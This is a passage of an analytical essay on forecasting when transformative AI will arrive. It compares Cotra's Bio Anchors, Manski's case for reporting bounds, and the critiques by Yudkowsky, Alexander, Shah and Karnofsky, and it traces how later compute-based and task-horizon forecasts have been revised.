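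Multiplying produces a single hump, also at 10³⁴·⁵, and gives that same range a 36% chance. Roodman acknowledged that it was weird for the combined estimate to fall between the originals, in a range they gave little probability. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks rather than apply the formula mechanically, and he came to favour a single model with two levels of training. The lower level is the training of one network, which corresponds to an animal's learning as it grows up. The upper level is the search for a good design, which corresponds to evolution in nature and to the work of AI researchers.

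Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum defended averaging the anchors' distributions. They argued that multiplying distributions is right for two measurements of the same quantity, such as readings from two thermometers in one room, but that Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses, since a system can't need both a short horizon and a long one. On this reading, the average correctly states what Cotra believed, and the problem arises only when someone reduces its two peaks to a median that may fit neither hypothesis.

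This defence seems right about what the anchors are, but it leaves open whether they are any good. The LessWrong critic of Bio Anchors accepts averaging over possibilities when the process that produces them is sound. A planner estimating the funding needed for malaria can average over the drugs the United Nations might choose, because the planner knows the drugs and roughly what they cost. The critic doubts that anyone in 2020 could produce a comparable list of ways to build transformative AI. Cotra assigned 10% probability to "none of these", but that covered only compute requirements higher than evolution's, so it did not allow for a route she had missed that needed less compute.

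The success of averaged forecasts in other fields is weaker support than it looks. Climate scientists often average their models because the average has matched past climate better than the individual models have. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that algebra guarantees some of this advantage, because under squared error an average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. If two people predict 2040 and 2060 and the event happens in 2100, their squared errors are 3,600 and 1,600, with an average of 2,600. Their average prediction, 2050, has a lower squared error of 2,500, even though both forecasts were at least 40 years too early.

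### Manski's case for reporting bounds

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since the 1990s that researchers should often report only a range. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011), he criticises exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government. In March 2010 it told Congress that the health care reform known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office expressed no uncertainty about that figure in its 25-page letter, and newspapers repeated it as fact. For the decade after that, the office gave only a "broad range". Uncertainty grows with time, but as Manski observes, it can't begin abruptly in year eleven.

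He bases the criticism on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Suppose 70% of people respond to a survey and 60% of those say yes. If the researcher assumes nothing about the others, the share of the whole population who would say yes could be anywhere from 42% (if none of the others would) to 72% (if all of them would). Assuming that the others resemble the respondents gives exactly 60%. The data are the same in both cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption.

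Forecasters can also combine bounds without averaging them. Manski gives an example in which three clinicians' records imply that a patient's chance of survival is 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is really the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Roodman wanted something close to this from the anchors, but it isn't possible if the ranges don't overlap, because then at least one of the assumptions behind them is false.

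Manski's colleagues resisted bounds. At a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In a story that Manski calls perhaps apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson dismissed an economist's forecast with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A more technical objection is that honest bounds may be too wide to use. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, but he later played the idea down because the resulting errors were so large. Manski answers that a wide bound correctly reflects how little the evidence supports.

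*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) goes through the arguments for single numbers more systematically. Manski found little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty, though some cope better than others. He accepted that a single number makes decisions simpler, and that accounts and legal formulas require one. For example, the US government can't divide seats in Congress between the states using a range for each state's population. But a planner who treats one number as the truth has no reason to diversify or pay for more research, which are often the best responses to uncertainty. Manski proposed that the budget office give a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. It could still mark a conventional point between them for the official accounts.

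For AI timelines, this would mean publishing dates or probabilities under each set of assumptions the forecaster finds credible, without weighting them. As Manski acknowledges, the method assumes that the truth is among the listed possibilities, and it may not be. A bound based on Cotra's growth trends could have missed the faster growth that Crox found, just as her median did.

### When a wide range changes a decision

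Whether the width of a range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a funder can pay for a safety programme that is useful only if transformative AI arrives by 2036. If p is the chance that it does, B the programme's benefit in that case and C its cost, the expected gain is p × B − C. The programme is worth funding when p is greater than C/B.

Under Cotra's conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings, p is 2%, 18% and 45%. The table gives the expected gain for three different benefits, assuming the programme costs $1 million.

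| Benefit if AI arrives by 2036 | Cost ÷ benefit | At 2% | At 18% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | +$1 million | +$17 million | +$44 million |
| $10 million | 10% | −$0.8 million | +$0.8 million | +$3.5 million |
| $1.67 million | 60% | −$0.97 million | −$0.7 million | −$0.25 million |

At a ratio of 1% the funder should pay under all three settings, and at 60% the funder should wait under all three, so the twentyfold disagreement about p doesn't affect either choice. At 10%, the choice depends on p. For any ratio between 2% and 45%, people who agree about the programme's cost and benefit can disagree about whether to fund it solely because their forecasts differ.

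The same test works for the supplier facing a carbon fibre market of $10 million to $10 billion. A supplier who needs a $5 million market to break even should build the factory, but one who needs $500 million can't decide from the range alone.

A median year would not have helped with any of the rows, because a forecast with a median of 2052 might give a 2% or a 30% chance of arrival by 2036, depending on the shape of its distribution. The most useful single number for this funder is the probability of arrival by its deadline, so a funder with a different deadline needs a different number.

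In the contested middle row, the choice depends on whether the funder will put weights on the three settings. A funder who thinks them equally likely needs only their average, 21.7%, and should pay because it is well above 10%. That is a good argument for a single number, provided the funder trusts the weights. For people who don't, Manski recommends minimising the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The regret from paying is largest if p is 2%, when the funder loses $0.8 million in expectation. The regret from waiting is largest if p is 45%, when the funder forgoes $3.5 million in expectation. The funder should therefore pay under this rule too. If the programme can be funded in part, with benefits in proportion, the funder can cut the largest possible regret to $0.65 million by funding about 81% of it, which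 is the best choice under the rule.

The width of the range also determines how much the funder should spend on better forecasts. With equal weights on the three settings, paying for the programme now has an expected gain of $1.17 million. If research could first establish which setting was right, the funder would pay unless the answer was 2%, and the expected gain would rise to $1.43 million. The research is therefore worth up to about $270,000. At ratios of 1% and 60%, it is worth nothing to this funder, because none of the three answers would change the decision.

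## The arguments for publishing, withholding and publishing only bounds

Averages, bounds and funding rules are useful only if the estimates behind them contain some information about when transformative AI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks Cotra's estimates contain almost none. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues this in a dialogue with imaginary opponents. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.)

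This is an objection to the method, whereas the carbon fibre commenter objected only to releasing the number. Someone who thinks the method is worthless may still want it published so that others can find its faults, and someone who trusts it may prefer to withhold the number.

### Whether the anchors have any bearing on the date

Yudkowsky begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec points out that two errors of a factor of ten would move his date by only seven years or so. The same arithmetic converts Cotra's orders of magnitude into years. It limits how far the date moves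 if the estimate of the brain's computation is wrong, but not how far it moves if matching that computation was the wrong target.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He compares forecasting from the brain's computation to forecasting from its power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would expect human-level AI in the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take forecasts based on computation seriously only because they know less about that difference.

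He also denies that wide error bars help. Suppose the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, and a forecaster puts it at 200 today, when the cleverest people have an IQ of 190. On those figures, someone will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. If the forecaster made up the figure of 200, working it out in five ways and putting a wide interval around each result would still give a made-up date.

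Alexander puts the objection as a parody in *Biological Anchors*. A Victorian scientist wants to know when ships will travel through space, and uses the Moon for comparison because it already does. The scientist puts the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres (a tenth of the real figure) and the length of the longest ship, launched in 1858, at 200 metres. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will match the Moon after 10.8 doublings, in 2052, which is also Cotra's median year. Spaceflight actually depended on rockets, even though the trend in ship length was real.

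Alexander answers that computation, unlike length, can partly replace understanding. With enough computation, a program could play Go by searching every possible game, or rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better ideas reduce the computation needed, and Cotra's model includes a rate for this reduction.

Yudkowsky doubted that a single rate could represent the effect of better ideas. He reckoned that Cotra's rate implied AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should have been able to match any result from 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, replied that modern chess software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost more than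 a thousandfold. But he agreed that no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how hard the task is. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces Cotra's largest error to her reliance on an image-recognition benchmark that had become easy. Yudkowsky had found this weak input with his test, although he concluded that the whole model was beyond repair. When Crox put faster growth into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030. Many forecasters now expect a similar date, but their agreement is much weaker evidence for the model than a match with actual events would be.

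Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new way of using computation long before the 2050s. Alexander sees no such shift as of 2026. He considers the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which use extra computation while answering, too small a change to count. The LessWrong reply to his review says they are exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky had said in advance how big a change would qualify, so it is hard to count this prediction in either's favor.

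The most careful defence of the method is a comment on Yudkowsky's (2025) post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter calls compute-based forecasting "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches", and ranks it above asking people how close AI feels and how fast it is moving. The commenter is almost certainly Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, because the comment mentions working at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah did his PhD, and speaking with the research group AI Impacts in 2019, as Shah did.

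Shah thinks biology is relevant because people have compared natural and artificial designs in a few cases where the answer is known, and the comparison roughly works. He admits that this is limited evidence. The method assumes that the gap between evolved and engineered designs is about the same in different fields, and the written support for that is an eight-page document. He would trust the method more if someone chose the measurements to compare in advance, added more examples, and checked whether the gap was also constant in 1950 or 2000.

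Another commenter asked whether it is a mistake to rely heavily on a "kind of crazy" argument merely because it is the best available. The commenter reasoned that people can produce crazy arguments for every year, so one for a particular year should hardly change anyone's view. Shah agreed that adopting the resulting distribution wholesale would usually be a mistake. But he thought that someone with only vague opinions could reasonably update substantially on a crude argument if it had some connection to reality. The dispute with Yudkowsky is over whether this argument has such a connection, and a handful of comparisons, such as cameras with eyes, can't settle that.

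### Whether a long report lends authority to guesses

Yudkowsky objects to publication partly because of how readers would respond. He would like to say that several estimates are better than one, but he expects a "huge careful Very Serious Report" full of alternative calculations to make people trust the result more. Nor is he satisfied by a list of ways the model could be wrong, because he thinks those flaws are reason enough to discard it.

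The critic who wrote the LessWrong reply distrusts the genre for similar reasons. This critic thinks Bio Anchors took enormous effort, used many sources and was evidently written in good faith, but reached a conclusion that is basically nonsense. A commenter there retells an old story about a retired engineer who finds the fault in a machine, marks the spot with chalk and charges $500: $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The commenter argues that 169 pages of equations are only the $5 part of the job, because any bureaucracy can commission them.

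A long report can also make errors easier to find. Cotra stated each input separately, so Crox could compare them with later data and Alexander could identify the one that caused most of the error. Yudkowsky gave no similar inputs to check. He said he had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. That may be a sensible way for him to think, but it leaves other people relying on his authority even more than Cotra's readers rely on hers.

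However, openness did not prevent the error. Cotra's warning about algorithmic progress and her adjustable spreadsheet were public from the start, yet Alexander notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Experiments could show how much weight ordinary readers give to such warnings, but neither Yudkowsky nor Alexander offers any.

### Why uncertainty is no reason to expect a late date

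Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, argues for using fallible forecasts because of how people reason without them. They often conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. For years, he writes, people applied this reasoning to AI timelines, assuming that AI was far off because nobody knew when it would arrive.

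Alexander is mainly responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology like AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander replies that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would not be a reason to relax.

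He considers three ways to rescue the argument:

- Someone might appeal to a base rate, since no major invention has yet killed everyone. But about a dozen times an ancestral human species has given rise to a more intelligent one, and by Alexander's count the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. The answer depends on which comparison one chooses.
- Someone might list a hundred possible outcomes and give extinction 1%. The result then depends on how finely the list divides the harmless outcomes.
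- Someone might treat anything unproven as having no chance at all. Alexander compares this to early claims that there was "no evidence" of the coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated, coherent future, so long chains of argument tend towards pessimism. Alexander quotes this but doesn't answer it directly. The argument concerns bias in forecasts of harm and is weaker against a forecast of dates.

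Alexander's rule of giving a 50% chance to any statement one knows nothing at all about doesn't work for dates, because giving 50% to both "AI by 2030" and "AI by 2100" leaves no chance of AI in the seventy years between them. Spreading probability over the years consistently requires some view of what determines the date, and a crude model at least makes that view explicit. Alexander's 2026 review recommends treating such models as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

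Yudkowsky agrees that uncertainty runs both ways. One character in his dialogue insists that anyone unsure of their own views should move towards Cotra's median, because her wider distribution reflects more humility. Yudkowsky answers that a distribution with a median 50,000 years away would be even wider, yet it would imply about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years. So he rejects both the default assumption that AI is far off and the number Alexander would use instead. The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy is a good reply to people who dismissed Bio Anchors and went on assuming a distant date, but it doesn't show that Bio Anchors was informative.

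### Whether a new date changes what anyone should do

In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore argues for talking less about dates, regardless of how good any model is. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI. She thinks people have known for at least two years that the danger is too great and too close. She also argues that a plan that wouldn't survive small changes in the forecast is probably too fragile to pursue.

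She describes people who abandon projects that might be most valuable in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster and worse. They treat the median year as a deadline. Suppose a project due to finish in 2029 will be worth 10 units if it finishes before powerful AI arrives and nothing otherwise, while a quicker one is certain to be worth 3. If the median forecast is 2029, the slower project has about an even chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is about 5 and it is still the better choice. These people misuse the median, and a published distribution would help them avoid that mistake.

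Other people on the Effective Altruism Forum named decisions that depend on timing. The commenter tlevin asked whether the current US administration would make the most important choices about AI, whether someone should go to graduate school, and when philanthropists should spend their money. Another commenter pointed out that a pause campaign must also decide how fast to spend its money and what to prepare before a "warning shot", an early accident that alarms the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice for people concerned about AI, agreed that nobody should change plans month by month, but thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans.

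Most of these decisions have deadlines, such as the end of a presidential term in January 2029, so a median doesn't help much with them. David Manheim argued that the difference between five and seven years doesn't matter for policy if the measures needed are the same. Elmore's advice works best for people who have already chosen a course that suits most dates. But her belief that the danger is close is itself a rough timeline, and people who don't share it need another source for one. She accepts that a good estimate can be worth making for planning and outreach, and exempts *AI 2027* from her criticism.

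### Estimates that stay private

A forecaster who publishes nothing still has to act on some view of the future. Yudkowsky considers naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and worries about the effect of timelines on people's mental health. But he concedes that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050, and he had offered, not entirely seriously, the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030. Anyone trying to understand his choices has to infer his forecast from clues like these.

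When Shah was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, he asked someone from the foundation for their view on a question. They declined to give it because the foundation didn't want its grantees to tailor their beliefs to match. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to do that. But he also recalls that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views, which suggests the worry was reasonable. If a funder publishes its median forecast, its grantees may repeat it, and the funder may mistake that for independent agreement.

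Private estimates can still receive serious criticism. Roodman objected to Cotra's way of combining the anchors five months before she released the draft, and Shah says that Open Philanthropy usually spent a good deal of time on expert review before publishing a report. But the organisation chooses those reviewers, and they see the forecast only once. Because the model was public, Hobbhahn and Crox were later able to use newer data to find problems.

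Yudkowsky's strongest complaint in 2025 was that a respectable forecast can crowd out better warnings. He imagines a ship that has just hit an iceberg. A few passengers are starting to listen to someone shouting about the lifeboats when a person in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week. On this view, Open Philanthropy's statements about a 10% chance of AI by 2036 did harm because they sounded measured. Shah notes that most people at the time believed AI was a long way off, and thinks the foundation did well to take the next two decades seriously. Whether publication helped depends on whether its readers would otherwise have listened to more urgent warnings or assumed AI was far away, and Yudkowsky and Shah probably have different readers in mind.

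### Whether bounds leave room for a median

Holden Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms but still finds the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says that Bio Anchors "acts as if" one enormous training run will produce transformative AI and computation is the only major obstacle, though he believes neither. He says a climate model tries to include every major factor that affects the temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

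What he takes from it is a set of limits on reasonable opinion:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Over 50% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third to 90% | About 80% |

Cotra's forecast fits within his ranges, but so do many very different forecasts. Someone at the top of his range for 2036 has a median of 2036, while someone at the bottom of his range for 2100 has a median well into the next century. The ranges therefore barely constrain the median, and publishing a median of 2052 implies far more precision than they support.

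Yet Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 is itself a median. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but here he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. The year is thus his own judgement, informed by the model. Publishing a median is compatible with his position if the author presents it as a judgement informed by the model, beside the range of other defensible answers, rather than presenting 2052 as the model's finding.

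Unlike Manski's bounds, which follow logically from stated assumptions, Karnofsky's ranges describe how far someone could disagree with him before he stopped understanding why. They can be wrong in the same way as a point estimate, and the one for 2036 now looks too low. By Alexander's account, expectations in 2026 run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and anyone with a median of 2030 puts the probability by 2036 above 50%, the most Karnofsky was willing to entertain.

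A stricter bound can be derived from Cotra's reasoning that once a developer can afford one workable route to transformative AI, someone will take that route or a cheaper one. A workable route therefore sets an upper limit on the computation required. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that the route is affordable by 2052, and a reader thinks the route is 60% likely to then work without long delays. If those judgements are independent, the chance of arrival by 2052 is at least 30%, and unknown cheaper routes can only raise it. The reader could publish "at least 30% by 2052" without claiming to know the median.

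Yudkowsky disputed the 60% because he suspected that the design behind GPT-3, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that something close to that design was a strong contender. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 with large neural networks, but they have also added new training methods, so this supports Karnofsky's loose version of the claim more than it undermines Yudkowsky's narrow one. Yudkowsky also admitted that if the route might not work at all, the compute it would need isn't an upper limit, and he can't use it to show that Cotra's date is too late. He ended up making two separate claims, that the method reveals very little and that his own model gives earlier dates.

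Cotra knew that her estimate could be wrong in either direction and, according to Alexander, compromised by treating it as a central estimate. Her median therefore combines a calculation of when enough compute becomes affordable with a judgement that the omitted factors roughly balance. A reader who sees only "2052" can't separate the calculation from the judgement.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) rates trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, but gives specific timeline predictions a low rating because they have no track record and depend heavily on their inputs. That favours publishing the projection of available compute in a forecast like Cotra's with more confidence than the date.

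### Opinions about the method and about publication

The views that people hold on the method don't determine what they want released.

| | Does the method help to date AI? | What should be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Hardly at all | Neither this model nor years of his own |
| Carbon fibre commenter | Somewhat, for people who know its limits | No estimate with so many caveats |
| Shah | More than the alternatives do | Reports that others can examine, with less debate about dates |
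| Alexander | Enough for a small update | The estimate, for readers to treat lightly |
| Karnofsky | It limits the plausible dates | Probabilities with ranges around them |
| Elmore | Takes no position | Good estimates for planning and outreach, but fewer updates |

Shah defends the method more firmly than anyone else here, yet he thinks that discussing timelines often does harm because it "polarizes people and wastes time". He says that for technical work it is enough to know that AI could come soon. Conversely, someone who shares Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cotra's model has good reason to be glad that she put her parameter counts and training requirements online, since that allowed him to attack them.

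Better evidence about natural and artificial designs could bring Shah and Yudkowsky closer to agreeing about the method, but it would not resolve Shah's disagreement with people who enjoy debating dates, which is about how the debate affects them.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even a correct forecast may be dangerous to publish. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared their views would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the comment doesn't name the speakers or give their timelines.

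Sarma and colleagues call the general problem reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. The industry's association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms and governments coordinate their plans. A shared AI timeline could help safety researchers and regulators in the same way, but companies that want to win a race could use it too.

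Publishing a forecast can also make it inaccurate. Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by half an order a year, so that the wait is 24 years. If publishing the forecast draws in enough investment to raise growth to 0.6 orders a year, the wait falls to 20 years. The accurate forecast to publish is then 20 years, even though 24 was accurate while the forecast stayed private. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI. It probably mattered more in 2018 than it does now, when companies already know that AI is important.

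Another commenter wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't reveal. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, from which nobody can feasibly recover the text. A forecaster could post the string in 2018 and release the text in 2028. Anyone could then hash the text and check that the strings match, which would prove that the forecaster had not changed the prediction.

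The hashed text would need to include random characters as well as the forecast. Otherwise a reader could hash "median 2030", "median 2031" and so on until one matched. Forecasters would also have to commit to revealing the text behind every hash they posted, since someone could post hashes of twenty different predictions and reveal only the correct one. A hash would have held the 2018 speakers to their forecasts without alerting competitors, but it would not have exposed their reasoning to criticism or given anyone else a chance to prepare.

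Secrecy about short timelines also distorts the public record. If people who expect AI soon keep quiet while those who expect it later publish, outsiders who average the published forecasts will get a date that is too late, even if every forecaster is honest and careful. It is hard to know how often this has happened. One possible case is Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors, which gave earlier dates and came out two months after ChatGPT had made such dates easier to discuss. Shah doubts that Open Philanthropy held it back, because the foundation's reports typically took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. Someone who worked on the model's engineering says its basic argument existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the following year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results.

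## How published compute-based forecasts have fared

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check Cotra's median year. But her model also assumed yearly growth rates that researchers have since measured. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has published its code along with its forecast dates and has revised both several times since April 2025. These two records offer some evidence on whether publishing a forecast reveals its errors and whether the forecasters' stated uncertainty was wide enough to cover them.

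### Expected and measured growth

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's growth rates with figures from Epoch AI, drawing on Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model. Cotra came close on company spending and on how fast the price of computation would fall. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which explains part of the remaining gap in raw compute. Her forecast for algorithmic progress was much further off.

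| Yearly growth | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is her total divided by her figure for algorithms. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for the date.

Cotra had flagged algorithmic progress as the input she had studied least, but the sources she cited would not have led her to the right rate, 3x a year, either. The image-recognition study she relied on found that the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative task, which explains roughly 30% of her error on algorithms. The rest is the gap between the study's 1.7x and 3x. The fastest progress she cited was in software for a type of optimisation problem, where running times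 had halved every 13 months, or 1.9x a year. A distribution covering every rate she cited would have run from about 1.3x to 1.9x, well short of 3x. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one.

Alexander, following Hobbhahn, suggests entering each trend as a distribution, but this could have improved the forecast only to a limited extent. A formal sensitivity analysis would probably have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial, and Cotra might then have spent more time on it. But a range taken from the 2020 literature would still have been too low.

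Cotra's range of 22 orders of magnitude covered only the compute requirement, so her uncertainty about algorithms did not widen the forecast. She gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

Other people found the weak input, which was Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms would improve. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, guessed that they would improve faster than she assumed. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and Crox's full comparison came three years later. Neither Hobbhahn nor Crox could have found the problem from the median alone.

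### Davidson's revision and the date of 2030

Davidson's 2023 model, which Open Philanthropy published, keeps Cotra's framework and adds AI's own contribution to AI research. As AI takes over more research tasks, software and hardware improve faster, and investors spend more because the results look promising. Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines the end point as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Alexander's earlier review, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, reports the model's estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

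According to Alexander, these feedback loops moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox then moved the date to 2030 by using Epoch AI's growth figures. But *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post that matches Alexander's description of Crox's assessment, changed the training requirement as well as the growth rate. It raised yearly growth in effective compute from about 2.5x to about 12x (slightly different from Alexander's figure) and cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³².

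| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is the mean after including more cautious and more aggressive assumptions. The lower requirement moves the date further than the faster growth does, regardless of which change is applied first.

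The two changes also rest on very different evidence. Epoch AI measures growth in compute, but the new requirement starts from a judgement that the best AI systems of 2024, trained on about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, six orders of magnitude separate 1% automation from 100%, so full automation should take a little over five orders of magnitude more effective FLOP than those systems used. The post gives a range of 1% to 10% for the starting share, with the caveat that it is hard to ground empirically.

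So the 2030 date can't show that Cotra's anchors were right, because it depends on a much lower compute requirement than the one Davidson took from that work. With its anchors unchanged, Bio Anchors comes close to 2030 through faster growth alone, since closing Alexander's gap of twelve orders of magnitude at 10.7x a year takes until about 2032. Algorithmic progress was clearly the least accurate of the inputs that can be checked today. The anchors might still be wrong. Alexander notes that if AI must handle projects lasting weeks or months before it can seriously speed up research, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by a factor of ten or more, and the forecast held up because some were too short and others too long.

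*Takeoff speeds update* also listed signs that would distinguish its scenarios. In the aggressive scenario, around the end of 2025 AI would score close to 100% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by the end of 2026 it would automate all tasks. The best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, about nine months late. Readers can use this result to start judging the forecast in 2026, without waiting to see whether the economy is fully automated in 2030.

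### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model started from task length rather than compute. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, measures an AI's "time horizon": the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The simpler of the project's two methods extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply.

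In December the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a model driven by effective compute. It also changed the milestone to an Automated Coder, which is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. By November 2026 the group was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI that a company would choose, working without humans, over the best human researchers working without AI.

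| Forecast published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
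| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 for all the authors |

The names refer to Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who enter their own assumptions into a shared model. The first two rows use Lifland's settings for the time-horizon method.

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Four months later, the forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new METR data that led Kokotajlo to shorten the doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This second change was mostly a matter of judgment rather than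 measurement. At four months per doubling, it brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the shift in his median.

### An audit of the code

The correction in the second row came from outside. A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the April 2025 forecast. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to a curve that carried about 40% of the probability. On this curve the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

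4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so an AI that could do only nanosecond-long tasks in 2025 would still have an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved later, to 2035.

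The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a sensible reading of the curve, but it also means that the date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Nobody had measured that figure, and the original code treated it as certain. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if the figure is 5%, and after 30 months if it is 15%.

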